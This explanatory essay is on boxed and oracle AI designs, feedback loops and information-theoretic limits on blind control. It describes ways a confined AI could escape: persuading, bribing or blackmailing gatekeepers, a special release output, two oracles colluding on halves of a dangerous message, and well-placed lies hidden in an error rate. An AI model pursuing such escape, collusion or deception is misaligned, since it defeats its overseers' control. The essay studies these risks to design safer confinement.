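# Cutting the feedback loop in boxed and oracle AI designs

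## The feedback loop of a confined AI and where it can be cut

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. It is the best-known form of boxing, or confinement, which means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect the world or learn about it. Oracles are appealing because people could ask hard questions of a system more capable than they are and still make every decision themselves.

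Some proposals go further than isolating the AI and limiting it to a single text channel. They try to cut the feedback loop, in which the AI's output has an effect, the AI observes that effect, and the observation shapes its next output. These designs let the AI answer only once, wipe its memory after each run, or withhold information about the results of its advice. The rationale is that an AI that never observes the results of its earlier outputs will have difficulty steering anything complicated. Whether this holds depends on which part of the loop a measure cuts and whether the AI can still get feedback through another loop.

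### Boxes and oracles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its first long treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They turned to oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than expected, but found that even this narrower problem presents considerable challenges.

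A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes one possible physical box, a Faraday cage with no manipulators inside, surrounded by explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off and enclosed in a concrete bunker. Crude barriers work better here than sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but has no limbs to break through a wall. The paper also gives a political reason to prefer oracles. Groups with opposed values would never agree on what a safe autonomous AI should pursue, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

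None of this closes the channel that carries the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box and point out that the AI still affects the world, because people read what it writes and act on it. An oracle with a reason to get out could try persuasion, bribery or blackmail, or give answers that look harmless but have consequences that eventually lead to its release. The usual evidence that an AI could get out by talking alone comes from a role-playing game in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI against volunteers who stood to receive $10 if they kept him in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded them to release him in three of five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the assumption that a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse will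 refuse. Even an oracle that never tries to leave can become so important to an economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a very small model of the problem. The oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked it a question. It can give an ordinary output, which ends the run, or a special output, *e*, which eventually gets it released. Release earns the highest possible reward, so any reward-maximizing system clever enough to find *e* will choose it. The model is deliberately pessimistic, because a design that holds up against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also hold up against a weaker one. Its conclusion depends on two premises, that a message like *e* exists and that sending it leads to the highest reward.

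### The four links

For example, a city's transport office might ask an oracle every Monday how to cut traffic. The oracle's first output is a recommendation for longer green phases on the ring road. Engineers reprogram the signals, and the effect on the world is that the ring road flows better and some drivers switch to it from the centre. Road sensors register the change, and the office attaches the week's figures to its next question, which gives the oracle an observation. The last link is retention, which means the figures must be stored in a conversation log, a file of notes or the model's weights until they can influence an answer.

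With all four links, the oracle can use its second answer to correct its first. By the tenth Monday it has the results of nine experiments on the city, although nobody gave it control of any traffic lights. Control engineers call this closed-loop steering, as opposed to open-loop steering, which follows a plan fixed in advance.

| Link | Measures that act on it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
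| Output | One-shot answers, rate limits, short lists of allowed answers | The content of whatever answer people do receive |
| Effect | Nobody reads the answer, or nobody acts on it | Very little, but the city gets no advice either |
| Observation | Delay and filtering of incoming data | Hints in the wording of the next question |
| Retention | Memory wipes between runs | Records that people keep and later feed back in |

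Completely breaking any one link stops the feedback loop. Most practical measures are only partial, so they slow the loop or reduce the quality of its feedback without stopping it. If the transport office holds back its sensor data for a month, the oracle can still adjust its answers, but monthly instead of weekly. If the office publishes only a citywide average, the oracle can no longer see results for individual junctions but can still tell a good month from a bad one.

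*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* favours limiting output. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone, though each further question gives it another chance. The paper then ranks three other measures from most to least useful: resetting the system after each run, running it on nested virtual machines, and restricting its input. Restricting input comes last because the questions themselves reveal information. If the office strips out every sensor reading and then asks how to clear the new queue at the north bridge, the oracle learns where the traffic went. People also cannot calculate how much a better reasoner could infer from a given message, so they would not know which of their questions had given something away. The ranking is based on argument alone, not experiment, but such leaks are hard to avoid for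 any oracle that must know something about its subject to be useful.

The effect link gets less attention from designers of confinement, for an obvious reason. The city consults the oracle because it wants an effect.

### Control, learning and selection

People who say that a design "has no feedback" may mean any of three processes, which differ mainly in where the results of past outputs end up.

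Control happens within an episode, a bounded run after which the operators stop or reset the system. The oracle gives an answer, receives the results during the run, and adjusts its later answers without any change to its weights. An engineer who spends an afternoon trying out the traffic oracle's signal timings and reporting the sensor counts back to it closes this loop.

Learning changes the model's weights, so wiping the conversation log does not undo it. This happens, for example, if the vendor retrains the oracle every quarter on whether congestion fell after its advice. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an oracle trained on human reactions learns which responses make reward more likely, and so also gets practice in modelling and influencing the people who give the reward.

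Selection acts on whole models from outside. A vendor might lease twenty variants of the oracle to twenty cities and renew only those whose cities report less congestion. No variant needs to observe or remember anything, because the list of surviving variants records what worked. An outer loop is a slower process of this kind that acts on the results of many episodes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a deliberately small test in which selection, but not learning alone, led a learner to accept more error now in exchange for less error later. The learner has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is zero for both. However, predicting above 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first number at the next step, making it trivial to predict.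 Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and lowers the error later.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, where each update reflects only the current error, almost never chose the high prediction. Krueger and colleagues then put the same kind of learner in population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and at intervals overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. They did not change the loss function. Large populations now often moved towards the high prediction, because copies that happened to predict high worked in an easier environment and tended to score better at selection. The trap was built into the test, so the test doesn't measure how often real systems face such a choice. It does show that adding a selection step can make a learner stop ignoring the future, even when the learner's own objective stays the same.

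Blocking one feedback path in the traffic oracle also leaves the others open. If the office wipes the oracle's memory every Monday and sends it no data, this stops control from one week to the next, but quarterly retraining still feeds outcomes into the weights. If the office insists on frozen weights, the vendor can still drop variants that did badly elsewhere. If the office forbids both retraining and selection but leaves a live session open all afternoon, control continues unimpeded during that session.

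The newest proposal in this line, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), deals with the loops separately. It describes a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. Its "consequence-invariant training" explicitly rules out training gradients that come from the model's own deployed outputs, and it also rules out letting deployment outcomes influence which future models are kept. The predictor keeps no state between queries, which works against control across questions. The design deliberately leaves one path open. If someone later records what happened after the system gave its advice, that record may enter the dataset for a subsequent training run as an ordinary observation. A traffic predictor built this way could learn that the ring road filled up after its predecessor recommended it, but the congestion could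 not improve the predictor's score or make it more likely to be kept.

### Ability and incentive

Most of the later argument depends on the difference between ability and incentive. A system has the ability to do something if it can bring it about. It has an incentive to do it if doing so would raise its reward or score. "Incentive" here describes what the scoring rule rewards in a given environment and implies nothing about desires. Krueger and colleagues similarly define an incentive for a behaviour as present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance.

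Suppose the transport office scores its oracle on how accurately it forecasts next week's delays, and adds up the scores over a year. Delays are easier to forecast in a city where all the traffic runs through one corridor than in a city with a dozen usable routes. Advice that slowly funnels drivers into the corridor would therefore raise the oracle's total score while making the city worse to drive in.

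The office can remove the oracle's incentive to recommend funnelling, without removing its ability to do so, by scoring each forecast only on the coming week. Funnelling takes months, so it doesn't raise the oracle's score in the week of the recommendation. The oracle can still recommend it, perhaps by mistake. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it, and that the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

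The office can instead remove the oracle's ability to funnel and leave the incentive. It still scores the oracle on the yearly total, but lets it choose only from four signal plans that the engineers have already checked. Funnelling would still improve the oracle's score, but no single plan achieves it. If some sequence of the four plans would achieve it over a year, though, the yearly total rewards the oracle for finding that sequence.

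A cut that limits the AI's abilities fails when the designers underestimate what the system can do with the options it has left, so it becomes less reliable as the system becomes more capable. A cut that removes an incentive works only if the scoring rule rewards what the designers think it rewards and training has produced a system that pursues that score. It does not require the designers to outthink the AI in the same way.

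The small model with the special output *e* shows the same division. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle cannot output *e*, because it must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. Their counterfactual oracle can still output *e* but gains nothing by doing so, because it earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. A cruder way to remove the gain is to switch the oracle off after every answer, before anyone reads the answer, and give it no reward. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it also removes the incentive to give a useful answer.

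An incentive can also be present but hidden, in the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, when the learner behaves as if it were not there. This is easy to mistake for having removed the incentive. In their prediction test, guessing high always had a benefit, but gradient descent could not pick it up, while population-based training could. The incentive is similarly hidden from a traffic oracle trained only on this week's error in a city that still counts the yearly total. The oracle's good behaviour depends on the training method, so a vendor can undo it by selecting among variants on yearly results, without changing the training objective.

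### From containing a finished system to training a disinterested one

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* drew this distinction early on, under other names. It separates capability control, which limits what the oracle can do or know, from motivational control, which shapes what it pursues. According to the paper, people probably already know how to do capability control fairly well, and motivational control has the most room for improvement. The tools it lists include a high discount rate, so that distant results count for little, and a modified utility function that would make the oracle indifferent to how its answers affect the people who read them. The counterfactual oracle of 2017 is meant to achieve the same indifference with a simple reward rule.

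Researchers still propose plain containment. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes holding many different superintelligences in separate boxes. It does not explain how to build the boxes, and it acknowledges that using many of them raises the risk that at least one system escapes. If each box had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the rest, twenty boxes would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure.

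Bengio and colleagues describe older oracle work as trying to get disinterested answers from a finished superintelligence by containing it. They would instead train the system inside the box, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes. Their safety theorem assumes, among other conditions, that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss and that training does not happen to concentrate on them. The theorem covers only the predictor, not any agent that someone builds on top of it.

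Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, doubt that anyone could build such an oracle and keep it isolated. They repeat the 2012 warning that isolation guarantees little if the AI is misaligned with its users, and add that advice can change the outcome it was meant to inform. They also note that building one oracle would be evidence that other people could build another, which is a problem no box can solve.

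## What an AI can steer without feedback

The usual support for expecting an AI without feedback to steer badly comes from chaos theory and control theory, and the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can predict a chaotic system in detail far ahead, however intelligent they are.
2. A controller can often keep such a system on course anyway, by making frequent small corrections.
3. To make the right correction, the controller has to observe where the system has got to.
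4. An AI without observations therefore has to rely on prediction, which soon fails.

The conclusion applies only to chaotic or otherwise unstable systems, so its value for confinement depends on how many harmful plans have to involve such a system.

### Why intelligence buys little foresight

A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially over time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent system could predict. Every measurement has limited precision, and at the smallest scales thermal noise and quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove. Because the error grows exponentially, a more precise initial measurement extends the forecast only logarithmically. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess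 based on the local historical climate.

A simplified pinball table makes the growth in error easy to calculate. The ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. If the ball strikes a disc slightly to one side of where the player expected, the surface there faces a slightly different direction, and the ball leaves at an angle that is off by twice that difference. After the ball crosses the 5 cm gap, its position is off by at least 2 × 5 cm / 2 cm = 5 times the original error. A player who can place the ball to within 0.08 mm, about the width of a human hair, will be off by 10 mm after three bounces and 50 mm after four, which is enough to miss a disc. Placing the ball to within the width of an atom would be 800,000 times more precise but would extend the forecast only to about 12 bounces.

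*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, applies this to a boxed AI. It criticizes a scenario in which the AI says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because some step would depend on something chaotic, but concedes that few people's views on AI risk depend on this particular scenario.

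For an oracle, the most important link in any such chain is the person who reads the answer, and it is unclear how much chaos limits an AI's ability to predict people. According to AI Impacts, chaos typically makes neurons impossible to predict in detail more than a second ahead. If so, an AI could not reliably test messages on a simulated gatekeeper and pick the wording that worked. But Heninger and Johnson consider it an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies small differences, and they accept that a chaotic system can have predictable statistics. An oracle could therefore predict that most drivers will take the faster road without predicting each driver's thoughts.

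### Corrections in place of forecasts

People can sometimes control what they cannot predict. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which lets people partially control the weather as long as they adjust their inputs daily. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also means that control takes less effort, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. But knowing which way to push requires a recent observation.

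Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated this with the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each number x in a sequence determines the next by the formula r·x·(1 − x). With r set to 3.7825, the sequence jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. It would stay at about 0.7355 forever if it landed there exactly, but any deviation grows. The controller acted only once the sequence came within a narrow window around this value, and then changed r slightly at each step in proportion to the observed deviation. They switched the controller on at step 50 and off at step 150. The sequence stayed close to the target in between, and the irregular jumps returned as soon as the corrections stopped.

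Another simulation, of about 10,000 trajectories, tested how much the quality of the observations mattered. The sensor reported only which small interval contained the current value. In theory, the controller could at best hold the sequence within a range about 1.5 times as wide as that interval, and in the simulation it came close to this limit. Coarser observations therefore loosened its control in proportion. The controller was a one-line formula, not an AI model, so the simulation shows how much feedback helps a very simple controller but doesn't measure what a more capable one could do without feedback.

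Similar methods work on systems much more complex than a one-line equation. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as reducing uncertainty, given sensor measurements, and applies this approach to lower drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

### What one observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, had already proved an exact limit on how much an observation can help. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a system with four equally likely states has 2 bits, and a system whose state is certain has none. Reducing entropy is a precondition for control, because holding a system in a chosen state means making that state nearly certain. The limit is:

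ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it observes the system before acting, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any action achieves without an observation. I(X;C), the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's choice of action C, measures how much the controller has learned about the state. It is zero if the controller chooses without observing the system. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit to the largest reduction possible without observation. The bound applies to a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit, so a controller that observes the system again before every action can keep gaining further reductions.

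The simplest example is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the controller may either flip or leave alone. A controller that cannot see the bit cannot reduce the uncertainty, because both values remain equally likely whether or not it flips the bit. Deciding at random whether to flip doesn't help either, and Touchette and Lloyd show that in general no random mixture of blind actions does better than the best single one. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends up as 0. This uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, the most that amount of information allows. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each observation provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and the final value is also wrong 10 per cent of the time.

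If the controller also has an action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, it can remove the whole bit of entropy without observing it, and the sensor becomes useless. How much an AI loses without observations therefore depends on whether it has actions of this kind.

One bit of information can also let an AI reduce entropy by more than one additional bit. Suppose a traffic jam is equally likely to be at any of four junctions, and the city's oracle can recommend one of two signal plans. Plan A clears a jam at the north or east junction and has no effect on the other two, while plan B clears a jam at the south or west junction. If the oracle recommends plan A without knowing where the jam is, the plan works half the time and reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If the oracle learns which pair of junctions contains the jam, which is one bit of information, it can always recommend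 the plan that works. The entropy then falls from 2 bits to zero, which is 1.5 bits lower than without that information.

This doesn't break the bound, because Touchette and Lloyd's later work defines the open-loop term as the largest reduction possible without feedback from any starting distribution, including those where the controller already has partial information about the state. But it does mean a designer should not judge a leak by its length. A yes-or-no hint is most valuable to an AI that already has effective actions and only needs to know which one to use.

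The proof makes no assumptions about how the controller works, so the limit applies at any level of intelligence. A more capable AI may still do better than its designers expect, because the open-loop term depends on the available actions, and the AI may find some nobody else has thought of.

### The minimum rate of feedback

In an unstable system uncertainty grows by itself, so a controller needs a steady supply of information just to prevent things from getting worse. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit the version for linear systems, in which errors grow or shrink by constant factors, to the engineers Girish Nair and Robin Evans. A controller can stabilize such a system if and only if its feedback rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

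R > log₂|η₁| + log₂|η₂| + …

where the sum includes every growth factor η of size 1 or more (in technical terms, the unstable eigenvalues of the system). If errors triple at each step in one direction, grow by half in another and shrink in a third, the controller needs more than log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5, or about 2.17 bits per step. The direction in which errors shrink costs nothing.

At any moment the controller knows only that the system is somewhere within a region of possible states, and instability enlarges that region at each step. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R parts of the region contains the system. If the region grows faster than the messages can narrow it, the controller eventually loses track of the system. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, proved that this limit holds for almost any way of encoding the messages and choosing the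 corrections. They deliberately ignored limits on computing power, so a more intelligent controller faces the same limit.

The messages can be very crude. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) considered a sensor that must choose every message from the same fixed set. If errors grow by a factor *a* at each step, the smallest set that can stabilize the system has ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. Two messages are therefore enough for any system whose errors grow by a factor of less than two at each step.

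For example, suppose that errors grow by half at each step, that disturbances add at most 1 unit, and that the controller initially knows the system is within 20 units of its target. The sensor reports only whether the system is to the left or the right of the target. This halves the range of possible positions, and the controller then shifts the system so that the remaining range is centred on the target. After one step the system is within 16 units of the target, then 13, then 10.75, and the bound approaches 4 in the long run. To deal with rare large disturbances, Kostina and colleagues occasionally use a message to check whether the system has escaped its expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again. The controller has to remember earlier messages to interpret the next one, so this scheme needs retention as well as observation.

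These results weaken the case for confining an AI by reducing its observations to almost nothing. If deviations in the city's traffic grew by 40 per cent a week, a weekly report of "too high" or "too low" could be enough for the AI to hold them in check. The same report every four weeks would not be enough, because the deviations would grow by a factor of about 3.8 between reports, and each report would need at least four possible messages.

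### Pinball with a view of the ball

Suppose a controller can observe the pinball and nudge it after each bounce. The error grows fivefold per bounce, and each bit the controller receives halves it, so R bits per bounce reduce the growth factor from 5 to 5/2ᴿ. The controller therefore needs more than log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits per bounce to hold the ball on its path. With fewer bits, it can slow the growth but not stop it. The launch error of 0.08 mm has to grow 250-fold to reach 20 mm, the radius of a disc.

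| Information per bounce | Growth of the error per bounce | How long control lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | About 3.4 bounces |
| 1 bit | 2.5 times | About 6 bounces |
| 2 bits | 1.25 times | About 25 bounces |
| 3 bits | 0.625 times (it shrinks) | Indefinitely |

The benefit of extra information varies greatly from bit to bit. The first bit adds fewer than three bounces of control, whereas going from 2 bits to 3 extends control from about 25 bounces to indefinitely many. Someone who gradually reduces an AI's feedback might therefore notice little change until the rate falls below the threshold, after which the AI can steer only for a limited time.

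These figures assume that a fresh observation arrives after every bounce. An old reading is less useful because the error has grown since it was taken. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) analyzes what happens when the channel's capacity varies at random. In the pinball case, a missed observation multiplies the squared error by 25. If at least one observation in 25 goes missing at random, the average squared error grows without limit, even if every other observation is perfect.

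The calculation uses the linear theorem as an approximation, since real bounces are not linear. The factor of 5 is the minimum for head-on collisions. At 60 degrees from head-on, the factor is at least 10, and the threshold rises to about 3.32 bits. Nair and colleagues extended the theorem to smooth nonlinear systems close to a chosen operating point, which supports using it while the ball stays near its intended path. Their result does not offer the same support for bringing back a ball that has already strayed. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes stabilizing a nonlinear system near a point and stabilizing it from anywhere as fundamentally different problems, although similar methods handle both in linear systems.

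### Where the argument gives way

The mathematics behind the argument is sound, but it doesn't prove that an AI without observations is harmless. That conclusion also relies on the weak assumption that a harmful plan must at some stage depend on fine control of an unstable system.

Some actions stabilize a system without any observation. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it will stay up if a motor vibrates its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor has no sensor, yet the pendulum recovers from small knocks because the vibration pushes it back towards upright. Other actions force the same outcome from any starting state, like the action that sets the bit to 0. If the transport office closes the ring road, the road will be empty by the evening, whatever the traffic was like in the morning. An oracle could recommend the closure without any sensor data and be confident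 of the result. In Touchette and Lloyd's bound, such actions have a large open-loop term, so an AI that uses them loses little when its observations are taken away.

A plan can also avoid the chaotic parts of a system. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI could outplay humans by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas or by reacting faster. But catching the ball requires visual feedback, and a blindfolded expert would soon lose it. An AI that has to fix its whole plan in advance needs a route on which errors stay small without correction, or on which every unpredictable stretch ends with something that returns the system to a predictable state.

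Predictable routes are common in places people have built, because people also dislike unpredictability. AI Impacts notes that traffic flow may sometimes be chaotic, but that city planners try to keep it smooth. The better they succeed, the further ahead anyone, including an oracle that never sees the results, can predict the effects of a new signal plan.

Many harmful outcomes do not need precise steering. A pinball player has to make constant corrections to keep the ball in play, but can lose it without looking. The bound and the data-rate theorem both concern holding a system within a small set of states. If almost any disruption would serve the AI's purpose, the set of acceptable outcomes is large, and a rough forecast may be good enough. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's model, a single output is enough to get the oracle released. Chaos makes such an output less likely to exist if the release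 depends on a long and delicate chain of events, but it matters much less if the output only has to persuade one reader to do one thing.

Repetition can also make up for some of the missing feedback. If a piece of harmful advice has a 20 per cent chance of working in any given city, independently of the others, an oracle that gives it to ten cities has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, without needing to find out where. The AI needs only the statistics of how cities respond, which often stay predictable even in chaotic systems.

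Readers can also make the corrections. The AI's answer can include instructions for what to do if the traffic queues get longer, and readers who share the AI's goal can watch the road and adjust the plan themselves. In both cases the readers supply the feedback, so the limits on blind control no longer apply.

The argument is strongest when people can see what is happening and want to prevent it. A recommendation to funnel all the city's traffic into one corridor might work if nobody reacted. But the engineers have the sensor data, and if they notice the corridor filling up, they can change the signals back within a day. An oracle that could also see the data might respond with a better-disguised recommendation. Without the data, it has to anticipate every countermeasure in its original answer, while the engineers can wait and react to what happens. The engineers have this advantage even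 if they are less intelligent than the oracle, but they need to notice the change while they can still reverse it and recognize it as a problem.

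## One-shot answers and limits on output

If operators let an oracle answer only once, it has to put its whole plan into that answer. This one-shot limit is easily confused with two other limits on output. It allows a single answer of any length. A cap on total output allows a fixed number of bits over the system's life, spread across any number of answers. A rate limit allows a fixed number of bits per day or week, with no end date.

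A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 32 options carries at most five. A 3,000-character page, at 8 bits per character, takes up 24,000 bits. An AI that answers one yes-or-no question a day would need almost 66 years to send that many. Limiting an AI to one answer therefore does little to restrict what it can say unless the operators also limit the answer's length.

A rate limit of r bits per day allows up to r × T bits in T days, and this maximum keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

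| Measure | Most bits after 1 day | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from a list of 32 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A cap of 40 bits in total | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One yes-or-no answer a day | 1 | 365 | 3,650 |

The rate limit allows the least on the first day and the most from the 41st day on. It only slows the feedback loop, but the delay is useful if people use it to check what the last answer did. Adding an end date turns a rate limit into a cap. For example, one yes-or-no answer a day for 30 days allows 30 bits in all.

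### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle gives one answer per episode, from a list L that people have checked in advance for anything that could lead to the oracle's release. Each answer carries at most log₂|L| bits, where |L| is the number of entries. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single yes-or-no question, and Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either answer would get it released.

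To allow more general messages, people can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit everything shorter. They then have to count the information that a message's length and timing can carry. There are 32 messages of exactly five binary digits but 63 of at most five, including a blank one, so letting the oracle choose the length adds almost one bit. Letting it also choose which second of a minute to answer in adds almost six more. Engineers can remove both choices by releasing every answer at a fixed time and in a fixed format.

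The list defines only part of the question. The reward defines the rest. Suppose L is a list of companies and the users want to know whose shares will rise most over the next week. They read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait. At the end of the week they rank the companies, give the reward and end the episode. The reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where r(o) is the company's final rank. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. With a thousand companies, the tenth best still earns 0.99. An oracle with some other reason to favour a company could therefore name any of the top ten and lose less than 1 per cent of its reward.

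According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out from the situation what its users want, so they could also ask for things they would recognize but cannot define. The score can then be a person's judgement at the end of the episode instead of a formula.

### When the best answer stays the same

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before anyone scores it, so the answer can change the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward "top answer preserving" if

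argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where o′ ranges over the list, E is the expected value and ∅ is a blank answer. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle said nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best when people do hear it. The two have to match.

For example, suppose that without the oracle's answer, company A's shares would rise by 4 per cent and company B's by 3 per cent. Buyers who hear the answer add half a percentage point to the rise of whichever company it names. If the oracle names A, A rises by 4.5 per cent and B by 3 per cent. If it names B, A still rises more, by 4 per cent to B's 3.5 per cent, and the oracle is wrong. A is the best answer either way, so the condition holds.

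Suppose instead that the buyers add two points. If the oracle names A, A wins by 6 to 3, but if it names B, B wins by 5 to 4. Both answers earn the full reward, so the condition fails and the oracle's answer determines which company wins. In this example, the condition holds only if the effect of the announcement is smaller than the one-point gap between the companies. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, gives a sample question about a thousand companies in which the programmer discreetly invests in the chosen company, which would help keep the effect small. But with a thousand companies, the gap between the best two may be tiny.

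### Why the reward must end with the episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require episodic rewards, so that the oracle gains nothing from spreading a harmful plan over several answers that are each harmless on their own.

A reader of Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* asked whether the design simply assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that the designers supply the reward, so in theory they can make it episodic, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training. But a trained system might still pursue something other than that reward.

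The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in the discussion under *Contest*. He rejected the inference that if manipulating people doesn't increase a model's reward, the model won't do it. He wanted an argument about which models training will find. The list is useful partly because it doesn't depend on such an argument, since even an oracle with long-term goals can only choose among the listed answers.

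### Two harmless halves

A list that is safe for one answer may not be safe for two. Suppose a city's transport office can close any of ten streets, five north of the river and five south of it, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Engineers have checked all 32 plans for the northern streets with the southern streets open, and vice versa. Both sets include the plan with no closures, so they have checked 63 plans. The other 961 close streets on both sides of the river, and any of them could cut off the hospital.

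Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with messages. In their example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They are tempted to ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't score either half until they have read both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Reading the complete message leads people to release both oracles, which can collect far more reward than they could have earned by answering correctly.

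Colluding can offer an oracle the higher expected reward even if it considers the other unlikely to collude. Suppose each oracle receives a reward of 1 if the two halves form the correct answer, 100 if they form the dangerous message and 0 otherwise. If an oracle assigns probability p to the other sending its dangerous half, its expected reward is 100p for colluding and 1 − p for answering correctly. Colluding has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The figures are invented, but the threshold will be low whenever the reward for release is much larger than the reward for a correct answer.

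The oracles might not need to exchange messages either. Two copies of the same program could each work out which dangerous message the other would choose. A reader of *Oracle paper* took this further, to oracles that run at different times. Let K be a set of answers that each improve the chances of release for all later oracles. Let K* be the event that some earlier oracle has already given such an answer, and O(K) the event that the current oracle gives one. The reader saw a possible problem if

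P(K* | O(K)) > P(K*)

The current oracle cannot change what earlier ones did, but if they reasoned in the same way, its own choice is evidence about theirs. Giving a harmful answer would then make it think it more likely that a freed oracle will rescue it before the operators shut it down. This could happen even with an episodic reward, because the rescue would come before the episode ends. An oracle that considers only what its answer causes would ignore this evidence, so the danger depends on how the system makes decisions, which the form of the reward doesn't determine.

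### A year of yes and no

A single oracle can also exceed the supposedly safe limit of 5 bits if people keep asking it questions. At one yes-or-no answer a day, its output passes the limit on the sixth day and reaches 365 bits after a year, 73 times the limit. A year of answers has about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹ possible sequences. At 5 bits per character, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation, 365 bits can encode 73 characters, or about one short sentence.

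Yes-or-no answers spell out a message only if someone reads them that way. A user could request a harmful computer program and then ask whether its first binary digit is 1, whether the second is 1, and so on, but the user would have to be willing to assemble the digits. An office that asks sensible questions about traffic would not find a hidden program in the replies.

Answers can also affect events without spelling anything out, because people base decisions on them. If each answer settles a choice between two options, ten answers select one of 1,024 possible courses of events, but the office has examined only the individual steps.

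Checking the oracle's accuracy still leaves it a good deal of this freedom. Suppose it answers 350 of the year's 365 questions correctly (96 per cent) and chooses which 15 to get wrong. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose those 15, so the choice gives it about 87 bits of influence. An auditor could mistake a few well-placed lies for an ordinary error rate.

### Checking each part before asking for the next

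As a remedy, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finishing with one oracle before starting another. The designers ask the first oracle for the first 5 bits, verify them, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking the second oracle for the remaining 5 bits. The first oracle has already received its reward by the time anyone can read the combined message, so it has no reason to start a message that would end dangerously.

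Working in sequence also makes certification easier. Once the office has chosen a plan for the northern streets, its engineers can check each of the 32 southern plans in combination with it. They need 64 checks in total to be sure of catching the plan that cuts off the hospital, compared with 1,024 if they checked every combination in advance.

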